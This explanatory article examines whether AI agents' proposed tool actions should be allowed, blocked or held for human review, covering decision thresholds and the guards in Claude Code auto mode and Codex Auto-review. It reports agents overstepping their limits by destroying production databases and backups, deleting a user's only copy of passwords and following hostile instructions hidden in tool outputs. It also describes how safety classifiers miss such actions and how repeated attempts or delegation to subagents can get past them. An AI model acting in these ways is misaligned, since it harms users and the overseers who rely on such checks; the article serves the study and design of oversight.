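# Holding AI agents' actions for human review versus allowing or blocking them automatically

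## What can be done with an agent's proposed action

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which are software functions that run commands, edit files, query databases or send email. The agent carries out a task through a series of actions, often without anyone watching each one. Some of these actions do damage. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases. In 2025 an agent from the software company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task, and in 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor erased a production database belonging to a company called PocketOS, along with the database's backup.

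Developers therefore place a *guard* between the agent and its tools. The guard is a rule, classifier or second AI model that checks a proposed action before it runs. It can allow the action, block it, or *hold* (quarantine) it, keeping it from taking effect until a person decides. Many guards can only allow or block, so their verdict is a *binary decision*. People who build and study agents disagree about whether holding is worthwhile and, if so, for which actions.

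### How a proposal becomes an action

A language model produces text, and other software must act on that text to do something like delete a file. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, breaks the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a request along with a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, which names a tool and the arguments to run it with. The application runs the matching code, then sends the output back to the model. The model either gives a final answer or makes further calls. A guard can therefore fit between the model's tool call and the application's running of the code.

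Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives developers a hook, a point at which their own code runs after the model has written a tool call and before the application processes it. A guard at this point should not trust anything the agent claims. *LEANGUARD* (2026) treats the proposed call as untrusted data and looks up the relevant facts in the underlying system, so a model cannot get an action through by asserting that the customer has already approved it. *AgentBouncer* (2026) works at a lower level, intercepting system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system. This helps when one harmless-looking tool call launches a script that does many things, because the guard can stop the bad operation and let the others proceed.

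An allowed call runs, and its output goes back to the model. If a call is blocked, the agent can still continue. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the guard returns a short explanation with each block, and the agent proposes a revised action from the same state. If the agent reaches the attempt limit without an approved proposal, the run fails.

Holding an action pauses the agent's run partway through. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how this works in the company's agent-building kit. Instead of running the tool, the run records a request for approval. The application receives that request with a copy of the run's state, which it can store if the review will take a while. Once someone approves or rejects the action, the same run resumes from that state.

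Holding an action for review also requires a rule for what happens if no reviewer responds. *ClawGuard* (2026), a guard against hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, puts ambiguous calls in an approval queue and pauses the agent. If nobody responds within the time limit, it blocks the call, so holding a call when no reviewer is available only delays the block. OpenAI recommends the same default for cybersecurity work.

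Frameworks often have more than three verdicts. Strands Agents' *Interventions*, the documentation of another toolkit, lists five: proceed, deny, guide, confirm and transform. The first four correspond to allow, block or hold, since "guide" is a block with advice on how to retry and "confirm" is a hold. "Transform" doesn't fit these categories because it edits the action before allowing it, for instance by removing a social security number from an outgoing email.

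### "Clean up old branches"

Many software teams keep their code in Git, which records a project's history. A branch is a named line of work within that history. Each developer has a local copy of the project, and the team shares another copy on a server. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's log of incidents with its own coding agent, in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete those from the server's copy, using the delete option of Git's push command.

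Suppose a guard intercepts that command. Is the action acceptable? The request alone doesn't settle it.

The user's consent is vague. Deleting branches is a natural reading of "clean up", but the user may have meant only the local ones and didn't say how old a branch had to be to count as old. It is also unclear whose branches these are. A branch that nobody has touched for six months may be abandoned or may hold a colleague's unfinished work, and the user may have no authority to delete it in either case.

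It is also unclear whether the team could get the branches back, because that depends on the server. On Microsoft's Azure Repos, a user can restore a deleted branch at any time, though Microsoft's *Restore a deleted Git branch from the web portal* warns that the branch's policies and permissions are not restored with it. GitHub's *Deleting and restoring branches in a pull request* describes a restore button for a branch whose pull request (a proposal to merge its changes) has been closed. A team that runs its own plain Git server may have neither option. Such servers usually keep a "bare" repository, one without working files, and by default Git does not log the past positions of branches there. This makes the lost work harder to find, unless a colleague still has a local copy. The command could be the same in all these cases, so a guard that checks only its text cannot distinguish a deletion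 that is easy to undo from one that could permanently destroy work.

An *ambiguous action* is one whose acceptability the guard cannot settle from the information it has. This is different from plain danger. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, argue that a binary verdict runs together two separate judgements: whether an action is harmful in itself, and whether it is appropriate given the user's context. They wrote a scheme for labelling agents' actions that keeps the two apart. Five patterns call for asking the user:

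- a safety-critical detail is missing, such as the amount of a payment
- the authority for the action is unclear or second-hand
- the target is ambiguous, as when two files share a name
- the action assumes something about the current state that nobody has checked
- the action is a single irreversible step with a high impact

Another five call for refusal whatever the user intended: leaking data, tampering with audit records, stealing credentials, harming a named person, and deleting or disabling things in bulk to break a service. A rough test is whether an answer from the user could change the verdict. The branch deletion becomes fine if the user replies "yes, the remote ones, I own them all", but no reply would make it fine to steal a password.

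Irreversibility fits this scheme a little awkwardly. Chen and colleagues would ask about a large irreversible step even when the user has nominally authorised it. The request may be clear in that case, but a mistake would do more harm. This distinction will matter because some people want a person to review uncertain actions and others want a person to review high-stakes ones, and these are not the same set.

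Consent and harm can also be graded separately in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a review of past sessions that graded actions on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of the harm. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In our example, an instruction that named the branches to delete would greatly raise the second score without changing the first.

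An *overreach* is an action by an agent that goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised. Qu and colleagues treat this as a problem of authorisation rather than skill, since an agent can finish the task perfectly and still do something unauthorised along the way. In one of their test scenarios, a user casually asks an agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and one is the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four agents they tested deleted the passwords.

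They also measured the effect of wording by writing each scenario in two versions, identical except that one stated what the user had consented to. On matched scenarios, Claude Code overreached in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. Real requests seldom include such a statement, so tests that spell out the permitted scope probably underestimate how often agents overreach. A similar benchmark in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gives agents 69 underspecified tasks in software operations and automatically checks whether they stayed on the intended target and within scope; the branch deletion could fail either check.

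### Misses, false alarms and the price of a hold

A guard with a binary decision can go wrong in two ways. A *miss*, or false negative, is a harmful or unauthorised action that the guard allows. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is an acceptable action that it stops. Anthropic measured both for the guard in its coding agent, using 52 real cases of overreach and 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees. Turning the published rates (17% misses and 0.4% false alarms) back into counts gives roughly this:

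| | Guard allows | Guard blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 52 overreaching actions | 9 (misses) | 43 |
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 9,960 | 40 (false alarms) |

The table's two rows come from different samples, so they don't show what share of blocks are justified. Anthropic picked the 52 cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. In everyday use, overreach is surely much rarer than 52 in 10,000 or so, and the justified share of blocks would then be lower than the roughly one half that combining the rows gives.

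Fewer false alarms usually mean more misses. Anthropic's guard uses a quick filter, then a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone would have stopped about 850 of the ordinary calls and missed three or four of the overreaching ones. The slower check clears about 810 of those ordinary calls, but it also clears about five overreaching ones that the filter had flagged. The calls on which the two stages disagree are obvious candidates for human review, but a reviewer would have to read about 815 of them to find about five bad ones, and in everyday use the share of bad ones would be even smaller.

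The table also assumes that somebody knows which row an action belongs in, which is uncertain when the action is ambiguous. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guard correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, "Clean up the PR" (the pull request) does not authorise overwriting the shared history, though it can seem to.

A hold postpones the decision until a reviewer can make it. This is attractive in the branch case, since the user knows what "old branches" meant and can say so in five seconds. But a reviewer can make the same two errors as the guard, a miss by approving the wrong deletion or a false alarm by rejecting a harmless one. So holding lowers the error count only if the reviewer judges the held cases better than the guard would have.

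It also adds a third cost, delay, which falls on good actions as well as bad ones. Software teams knew this cost before they had agents. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026), on the automated pipelines that test and release code, notes that a manual approval gate brings in a wait that only a person can end. It adds that pressure to ship can turn the approval into rubber-stamping, at which point the gate is redundant. The team then pays for the delay and gets nothing for it. (The case for holding rests on weighing these costs against each other, and the next section gives the formula.)

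Delay can also make an approval outdated. While the deletion waits, a colleague may push new work to one of the branches, so the approval that arrives an hour later no longer fits the situation. *LEANGUARD* addresses this by tying each confirmation to the exact proposal and a recorded version of the system's state, and by allowing it to be used only once.

### Reviewing before the effect and after it

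A person can also review an agent's finished output instead of a single action held mid-run. The agent drafts an email or opens a pull request with a completed code change, and someone decides whether to send or merge it. Nuro, a company that Anthropic presents as a customer, runs research agents overnight and has their pull requests ready for review by morning. As with a held action, nothing has taken effect yet, but the agent has finished its work, so no run sits idle during the review. The reviewer also sees the whole piece of work, whereas a permission prompt shows one command with little context.

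Having an agent produce a draft for review only works if the agent cannot release the draft itself. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a survey of the points at which coding agents require a human decision, lists approval of a plan before any edits, permission prompts before commands that modify the system, and an automatic check in Claude Code that stops the agent from merging an unapproved pull request or approving its own. Some work, such as deleting branches from a server, has no natural draft stage, but the agent can submit a list of the branches it proposes to delete as the draft.

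When review happens afterwards, the reviewer reads a record of an action that has already run. The review can lead to repairs or to tighter rules for next time, but it can't prevent the action. In the Strands Agents toolkit, for example, a denial issued after a tool call has no effect, and a request for confirmation at that point isn't supported.

Later review is still enough for much everyday work. Anthropic's guard lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without a classifier check, partly because a person can inspect those edits afterwards in the version history. Whether later review is enough for the branch deletion depends on the server. A reviewer could find the mistake a week later and restore the branches on Azure Repos, but by then it may be too late to recover them on a bare repository with no log.

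### Where the three views part

On one view, a guard should allow actions that are clearly fine, block those that are clearly harmful, and hold uncertain cases for a person to review. On another, the guard should decide every case itself and give the agent a reason for each block, so that the agent can try a safer way without waiting for a person (*deny-and-continue*). On a third view, certain kinds of action, such as deleting shared data, should always need a person's approval, however confident the guard is.

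Anthropic's guard would block the branch deletion, while the labelling scheme of Chen and colleagues suggests asking the user. Which is better depends partly on whether a guard can distinguish uncertain actions from clear ones, since holding uncertain actions won't catch mistakes the guard makes confidently. It also depends on whether people judge the held actions better than software does, even the hundredth of the day, and on how much waiting disrupts the work compared with how often a blocked agent finds an acceptable route by itself.

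## The case for holding uncertain actions for a person

The argument for a third verdict, besides allowing or blocking, is older than AI agents and comes from work on machines that read printed characters. In the 1950s businesses wanted to process cheques by scanning numerals printed in magnetic ink, but worn or smudged printing made some characters hard to tell apart. In a 1957 paper, C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation described when such a machine should reject a character, meaning decline to read it. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints that paper and Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections.

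### Chow's reject option

Chow assigned a penalty to each combination of true character and machine decision. The penalty was highest for a wrong reading, lower for a rejection, and lowest for a correct reading. Penalties could also differ among wrong readings, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. For each scanned character, the machine estimates the probability of each possible character, calculates the expected penalty for each reading and for a rejection, and chooses the option with the lowest expected penalty.

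The 1970 paper treats a simpler case, in which all errors carry one penalty, all rejections carry another, and correct readings carry none. The machine should reject a character whenever its best guess has a probability below 1 − t, where t is the penalty for a rejection divided by the penalty for an error. If the penalty for a rejection is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the machine should reject any character it is less than 90% sure of. A rejected character goes to a second scan or to a person.

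With accurate probabilities, this rule keeps the error rate at or below t. But it also rejects characters that the machine would have read correctly. In one of Chow's examples, a machine that must read every character gets an eighth of them wrong. It can avoid all these errors by rejecting three eighths of the characters, but it would have read two thirds of the rejected ones correctly. As the error rate falls, avoiding each further error generally means rejecting more correct readings, because the machine has to start rejecting characters it was fairly likely to read correctly.

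### Two thresholds for an agent's action

A guard faces a small version of Chow's 1957 problem. There are two possible truths, since the action is either harmful or acceptable, and three possible decisions. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, counting unauthorised actions as harmful. Let M be the cost of running a harmful action, B the cost of blocking one that the user wanted, and H the cost of a hold, which includes the reviewer's time and the delay. Assume for now that the reviewer always decides correctly, and that it costs nothing to run a wanted action or block a harmful one. The expected costs are then:

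- allowing: pM
- blocking: (1 − p)B
- holding: H

If an action has probability p of being harmful, allowing it has an expected loss of pM, where M is the loss from a harmful action. Blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − p)B, where B is the loss from blocking a harmless action. Holding it for a person has a loss of H. The guard should choose the option with the smallest expected loss. Holding has a lower expected loss than allowing when p is above H/M, and a lower one than blocking when p is below 1 − H/B. If M = 100, B = 10 and H = 2, the guard should allow the action when p is below 0.02, block it when p is above 0.8, and hold it in between.

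A guard that can only allow or block would switch from one to the other at p = B/(M + B), or about 0.09. Such a guard does worst at that point, where either choice has an expected loss of about 9.1. A hold there has a loss of 2, so it saves about 7. The saving shrinks to zero at either edge of the band. If the loss from a hold is more than 9.1, the guard should never use one.

Changing one cost at a time moves the band like this:

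| Costs | Allow when p is below | Block when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| M = 100, B = 10, H = 2 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| H rises to 5 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| H rises to 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 (no holds) |
| M rises to 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.80 |
| M falls to 5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| B falls to 3 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

If there is a band, M affects only its lower edge, B affects only its upper edge, and H affects both. People who disagree about whether to hold an action may therefore agree on how uncertain it is and disagree only about the value of M, B or H.

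Suppose a user has told an agent to "clean up old branches", and the guard estimates a 0.3 probability that deleting them from the server would exceed the user's wishes or destroy a colleague's work. On a bare server with no log of past branch positions, M might be 100. The expected loss is then 30 for allowing, 7 for blocking and 2 for holding, so the guard should hold the action. On a service where anyone on the team can restore a branch in a minute, M might be only 5. The expected loss for allowing is then 1.5, which is lower than for holding.

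B matters just as much. If a blocked agent would delete the local branches and report that it had left the others alone, the user loses very little. With B = 1, blocking gives a loss of 0.7 and is the best choice on the bare server. Much of the case for deciding automatically depends on the claim that B is usually this small.

Because of the asymmetry between M and B, 49 of every 50 actions held just above the lower edge are harmless. The holds are still justified, because fifty reviews at a loss of 2 each add up to the loss from one harmful action. But the reviewer has to approve a long run of harmless requests to catch the bad one, and these conditions produce approval fatigue.

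The two stages of Anthropic's guard disagreed on about 815 calls in the company's samples, and about five of those calls were overreaching. By the same arithmetic, sending all of them to a person is worthwhile only if missing an overreaching call is, on average, worse than making a person do 163 reviews. If each review is a five-second question, losing a database is clearly worse than that, but overwriting a scratch file clearly isn't.

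When misses are very harmful, the band can include nearly every action. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tested a guard that could allow an action or send it to a person. The penalty was 50 for allowing a catastrophic action and 1 for escalating a safe one, the same ratio as M to H in the first row of the table. On 125 actions by coding agents, the policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost all of them. The guard could avoid every miss only by escalating nearly every safe action too.

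Turan chose hard cases, such as installing a package, running a command disguised by its encoding, or deleting a folder that looks important but isn't. Ordinary work contains far more actions that are plainly fine, so the result probably overstates how much a reviewer would have to read. Turan also chose the 50 to 1 ratio of M to H, and a lower one would have let more actions through. Still, holding uncertain actions saves work only if the guard can confidently allow most of the others. At Turan's ratio, it must be more than 98% sure that an action is acceptable.

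The thresholds also depend on p being accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An agent's guard is especially vulnerable to these errors near the lower threshold, where an estimate of 0.01 instead of 0.03 lets the action run without review.

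### When the person knows more than the guard

Chow's machine decides whether to reject a character based only on its own uncertainty, regardless of whether the person who receives the case can do any better. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) proposes *learning to defer*, which takes that person into account. In its motivating example, a model produces risk scores for a judge, and whether the model defers should depend on the judge's expertise and weaknesses as well as the model's confidence. The paper's simulations, which include decision-makers who are inconsistent, are biased, or have information the model lacks, show that deferring this way can make the combined system more accurate and fairer.

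*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) gives a way to train such a system. The system learns two functions: a classifier that makes predictions and a rejector that determines whether the classifier or the expert handles a case. The training needs only samples of the expert's past decisions. The combined system's mistakes are hard to minimise directly, so the method minimises a smoother substitute. This substitute is "consistent", meaning that with enough data, minimising it also leads to the fewest mistakes. Research in the field continues, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) builds on work about choosing among several experts, consulting more than one of them, and controlling how much work each receives.

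For agents, this means that two actions with the same p can deserve different verdicts. Suppose one action deletes the old branches and another runs a script whose contents are hidden by an unusual encoding, with p = 0.3 for both, M = 100, B = 10 and H = 2. The user can judge the branch deletion in seconds, so the guard should hold it. But if the user can't decode the script and approves it anyway, holding it adds H without reducing the risk. The expected loss is then 32, compared with 30 for allowing the script outright and 7 for blocking it. The guard should therefore either block the script or send it to someone who can read it.

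*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a more general argument for letting a person decide. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to permit it or switch the robot off. These choices correspond to allowing, blocking and holding an action. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is.

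If the person chooses rationally and waiting itself has no downside, then waiting is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad. A rational person permits the action only if it is good for them, so by waiting, the robot carries out good actions and avoids bad ones. This holds even when the robot is quite confident, though the gain shrinks as its confidence grows.

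Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive the size of the gain from waiting. Waiting prevents some expected harm compared with acting, and preserves some expected benefit compared with switching off. The gain is the smaller of these two amounts, which in the notation above are pM and (1 − p)B. The two-threshold rule therefore amounts to holding an action whenever the gain from a person's correct answer exceeds H. For the branches on the bare server, that gain is 7 and H is 2.

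A guard should therefore treat an action as uncertain when a correct answer about it is worth a lot, which is not always when p is near one half. An action with p = 0.5 and a possible loss of 3 gains only 1.5 from a correct review. An action with p = 0.01 and a possible loss of 1,000 gains 9.9 if B is 10. The guard should hold the second and allow the first, even though p is much further from one half for the second.

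The robot in the off-switch game is always willing to wait because waiting has no downside. Holding a real action causes delay and takes a reviewer's time, which is the main reason to let software decide anything. The result also depends on the person's choice being related to whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the person permits plans at random, waiting can't beat the better of acting and stopping. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. A hold is also useless if the reviewer approves everything, and how far real reviewers fall short of the rational person in the game is an empirical question.

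### Facts that only the user has

The calculation so far combines everything that could be wrong with an action into a single number, p. Chen and colleagues instead want to judge separately whether the action is harmful in itself and whether it fits this user's wishes.

In the training data for their own guard, Chen and colleagues paired many of the tasks with a short profile of the user. A cautious profile required confirmation before any irreversible operation, while a permissive one approved recurring routine work in advance. The same action could therefore have the label "ask" for one user and "execute" for another. A third kind of profile imitated an attack on the agent's memory and contained an instruction to bypass a hard safety limit. An operator can adjust the guard's threshold to change how often it asks instead of letting the agent act on its own, but not to turn a refusal into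 permission.

A guard that can only allow or block must treat the branch deletion like either stealing a password or reading a file. If its only input is the action, it gives the same verdict for the cautious user and the permissive one, and is wrong for one of them. Even when blocking is right, an "unsafe" label doesn't show whether asking the user would have solved the problem.

A better guard could often get closer to working out what the user wants. It could check who last changed each branch and whether the team has already merged the work, read the earlier conversation for hints, or consult a profile like those above. Needing a fact that software can look up is a poor reason to interrupt someone, and some actions look ambiguous today only because the guard has too little access.

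But some uncertainty would remain. Two users with identical repositories and conversations might both type "clean up old branches", one meaning only the local copies and the other meaning the server's as well. A guard receives the same input in both cases, so however capable it is, it can't tell them apart. If 30% of such users would object to deleting the server's branches, then with the costs above, every automatic policy has an expected cost of at least 7 per request, compared with 2 for a hold.

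Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, make the same distinction for social media posts. A model sees certain features of a post and groups it with others that look alike. More data can reduce the model's uncertainty about how harmful such posts are on average, which is called *epistemic* uncertainty. The model is also uncertain about how one post differs from the others in its group. This uncertainty is *aleatoric*, and no amount of data on the same features can reduce it. Lykouris and Weng assume that human reviewers can see the difference because they aren't limited to the model's features.

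Platforms also commonly use two thresholds in moderation, keeping posts with low harm scores, removing those with high scores, and sending the rest to people. Lykouris and Weng criticise the use of average scores for this. Some kinds of post have an average far from the borderline but vary a great deal, and reviewing these can prevent more mistakes than reviewing borderline posts that are all much the same. They also object that fixed thresholds ignore how busy the reviewers are. Both criticisms concern where to set the thresholds, so the reason for having a middle band still holds.

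Reviewing an agent's actions differs from content moderation in a way that favours holding them. A moderator judges a stranger's post against a platform's rules, whereas the person reviewing an agent's action is often the one whose wishes are in question, and so has an authority over the right answer that no moderator has.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people can't correctly state all their wishes in advance for a guard to apply. The branch request suggests why. Someone who types four words probably hasn't considered whether "old" includes a branch that a colleague left three months ago. The question may occur to them only when they see that branch on a list of proposed deletions. A hold shows them the list while their answer can still change what happens.

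The user doesn't always have the missing fact, however. The colleague knows whether they still need that branch, but the user may sincerely approve the deletion and be wrong, so the guard should send the question to the colleague. If nobody can supply the fact with reasonable effort, a hold only adds delay, and the guard should block the action or let the agent leave the branch alone.

### Asking before the work starts

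A good objection to holding actions is that if the user has the missing fact, the agent could ask for it at the start. The user is still at the keyboard then, no half-finished run is waiting, and one answer can cover many later actions. Asking early does remove the need for many holds.

For decades, software assistants have had to decide when to ask a person before acting. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft's email program from the late 1990s. For each message the user opened, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. Based on that probability and the expected benefits and drawbacks of each option, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar without asking. One principle Horvitz drew from the project was that a system should ask about important uncertainties, while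 taking into account the disruption of asking needlessly.

More recent work applies this idea to agents that use tools. Chen and colleagues point to a system by Suri and colleagues that selects its clarifying questions by the expected value of perfect information, which is the improvement expected from a correct answer. The same expected improvement makes a hold worthwhile. A clarifying question and a hold differ in when the agent asks, which affects how burdensome the question is and how likely its answer is to matter.

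Suppose a hold later is four times as disruptive as a question at the start, because the user has to return to the task and the agent has to wait. Asking early is then better if the issue has more than a one in four chance of coming up. "Do you mean the branches on the server too?" easily passes that threshold, since the agent can hardly do the job without knowing. "What should I do if a branch contains unmerged work by someone who has left the company?" probably doesn't. An agent that asked about every such possibility would ask many questions, most of them about things that never happen.

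Asking the user a question early can replace a hold when the request is visibly ambiguous, the user is there to answer, and the answer will still apply when the agent acts. In Qu and colleagues' matched scenarios, Claude Code stopped overreaching once a statement spelled out what the user had authorised. The researchers wrote those statements knowing where the traps were, so a user's answer to a general question would probably help less. The guard also needs access to the answer, or it may hold an action the user has already approved.

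Other ambiguities appear only once the agent has started. It may list the branches and find that one has new commits from this morning, or that two have nearly the same name. It can stop and ask, but a question at that point has nearly all the drawbacks of a hold. An answer given before the agent starts can also go out of date, just as a delayed approval can, if a colleague resumes work on a branch before the agent deletes it.

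The hardest cases are those in which the agent doesn't know that it should ask. An agent that takes "clean up" to include the server's branches sees no ambiguity, and neither does one following hostile instructions that it picked up from a web page. Asking a clarifying question depends on the agent's judgement, which has failed in these cases. A guard outside the agent can still hold the command, provided that it interprets the request better than the agent did.

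Asking and holding also work well together. When LookOut couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it showed the user the whole week instead of guessing. Horvitz recommends such smaller but more reliable steps when a system is uncertain. An agent cleaning up branches could ask at the start whether to include those on the server, delete the local branches whose work the team has already merged, and hold the few doubtful server branches for approval. The user would then have one short list to review, with most of the work already done.

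## The case for deciding automatically

A held action waits until somebody approves or rejects it, but many people use agents so that they can do something else in the meantime. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, started an agent at ten one evening. It worked until five and left three pull requests for the morning. If it had stopped at half past ten to ask a question, it would have sat idle for most of the night.

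*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), based on interviews with Zhou and other customers conducted for Anthropic, also describes a guard that Zhou had begun building himself. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack. Zhou dropped this system when Anthropic released a guard that decides by itself.

Auto mode, a guard for Claude Code, involves a person only as a last resort, as does auto-review for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

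OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that constant requests for approval make people less safe, because people find ways to avoid them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that some users at OpenAI switched to a mode with no enforced limits, and that a sizeable minority wrote a standing permission for every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a computer can do. In its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic likewise presents the mode as a safer alternative to a setting that skips permission checks.

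An automatic guard only has to do better than no guard, or than a reviewer who has stopped reading, even if it does worse than a careful reviewer. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while 1,053 paid testers blocked 13.6%.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers. The first covers calls that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching code, and calls that match a permission the user has already set up. The second covers edits to files inside the project folder. Calls in these two tiers run immediately. A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

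A user's standing permissions could let the most dangerous calls bypass the classifier, for example by allowing every Python command. Auto mode therefore ignores permissions known to be that broad and restores them when the user leaves it.

The classifier is a language model instructed to judge what an action would do, however harmless the command looks. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier judges the contents of the script. It is also instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as destroying data irreversibly, disabling logs, running code from unknown sources and pushing changes that bypass review. An organisation can edit these rules, add exceptions and list the servers it trusts.

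The check has two stages. First, a model quickly filters calls by giving each a one-word verdict, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags a call, the same model receives the same material again, this time with a final instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Most calls pass the filter, so the second stage rarely runs.

In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, the reasoning stage cut false alarms on ordinary calls from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses on real overreach from 6.6% to 17%. Misses also rose on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, from 1.8% to 5.7%. The 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 real cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

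The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that the agent's arguments can't sway the classifier. It also removes tool outputs, because an attacker might have hidden instructions in them. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier did worse on the overreach cases. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

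This design limits what the classifier can check. When a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", the classifier receives that request and the delete command, but not the list of branches the server returned. It can't check whether the agent picked a branch from that list or made up the name, let alone whose branch it is.

Anthropic has since restored some facts to the classifier's input. The classifier now sees the current state of the repository before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and whether the destination is public or private before a push. Some of this followed a two-week exercise in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After the changes, the miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the classifier caught about half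 of those it had previously missed and began missing about 2% of those it had caught. Apollo built these attacks to fool the classifier, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in everyday work.

Another problem arises when an agent delegates part of a task to a *subagent*, a second agent that works under its instructions. In the subagent's session, those instructions look like a user's request, so almost anything they call for would seem authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task when the agent hands it over. It checks the subagent's actions again when the results come back, but by then it can only attach a warning.

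### When auto mode calls a person

Auto mode follows the deny-and-continue approach, and tells a blocked agent not to work around the restriction. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. When it runs without an interface, there is nobody to ask, so the process terminates.

The limits bring in a person when an agent is stuck, and they stop a determined or hijacked agent from trying variations until one gets through. If the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each harmful attempt, an agent that made three would get at least one through 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since the same misreading of the user's wishes may affect all of them, but a limit of three still leaves a fair chance that a harmful action gets through.

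Auto mode began as an optional preview on Anthropic's Team plan. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans, and on 22 October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 of Claude Code made it the starting mode on every plan for sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. Users can still choose another mode. However, if a project's settings file specifies auto mode, Claude Code ignores the user's saved default and starts in its built-in mode, which is now auto mode. Opening someone else's project could therefore override a user's saved choice of manual approval.

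### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI runs Codex in a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what a program can access. By default, Codex can read files, edit those in certain folders and run commands locally, but it can't use the network. It works without review inside these limits and must ask for approval to go beyond them, for example to contact a website or edit a file in another folder.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that answers approval requests in place of the user, while the sandbox and the rules about what needs approval stay the same. OpenAI separates the roles because the main agent has a task to finish and so has a reason to treat restrictions as obstacles. The reviewer's only job is to decide whether the action should run.

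The reviewer receives more than Anthropic's classifier. It gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only checks, though it rarely does. For the branch deletion, it could read the server's list of branches and check who last worked on each one. But hostile text in a tool's output may reach the reviewer as well as the agent.

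Fixed rules also settle many cases in advance. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) describes lists of websites that are always allowed or always blocked for its own agents, and rules that let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from a typical internal deployment:

| What happens | Actions |
|---|---|
| The action runs inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
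| The reviewer approves it | 713 |
| The reviewer denies it and the agent continues by a safer route | 4 |
| The reviewer denies it and the agent stops to ask the user | 3 |

Auto-review leaves the user three requests to answer instead of the 720 that manual approval would have required. This 240-fold reduction is consistent with OpenAI's report that sessions stop for approval roughly 200 times less often. The sandbox handles 93% of the actions before any model has to judge them, so a team that copied the reviewer without the sandbox would get a very different result.

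The illustration doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals or seven denials were mistakes. To estimate misses, OpenAI used synthetic cases to measure *recall*, the share of bad actions that a guard stops. Recall was 90.3% for overreach and 99.3% for three kinds of attack through hidden instructions: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering, the second figure fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer mostly allowed those extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. On the hard version of the MonitoringBench test, the reviewer rejected at least one action in 96.1% of the bad runs.

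OpenAI's Auto-review missed 9.7% of overreach and Anthropic's auto mode missed 17%. The two rates can't be compared directly, because OpenAI wrote its test cases and Anthropic collected its cases from real sessions.

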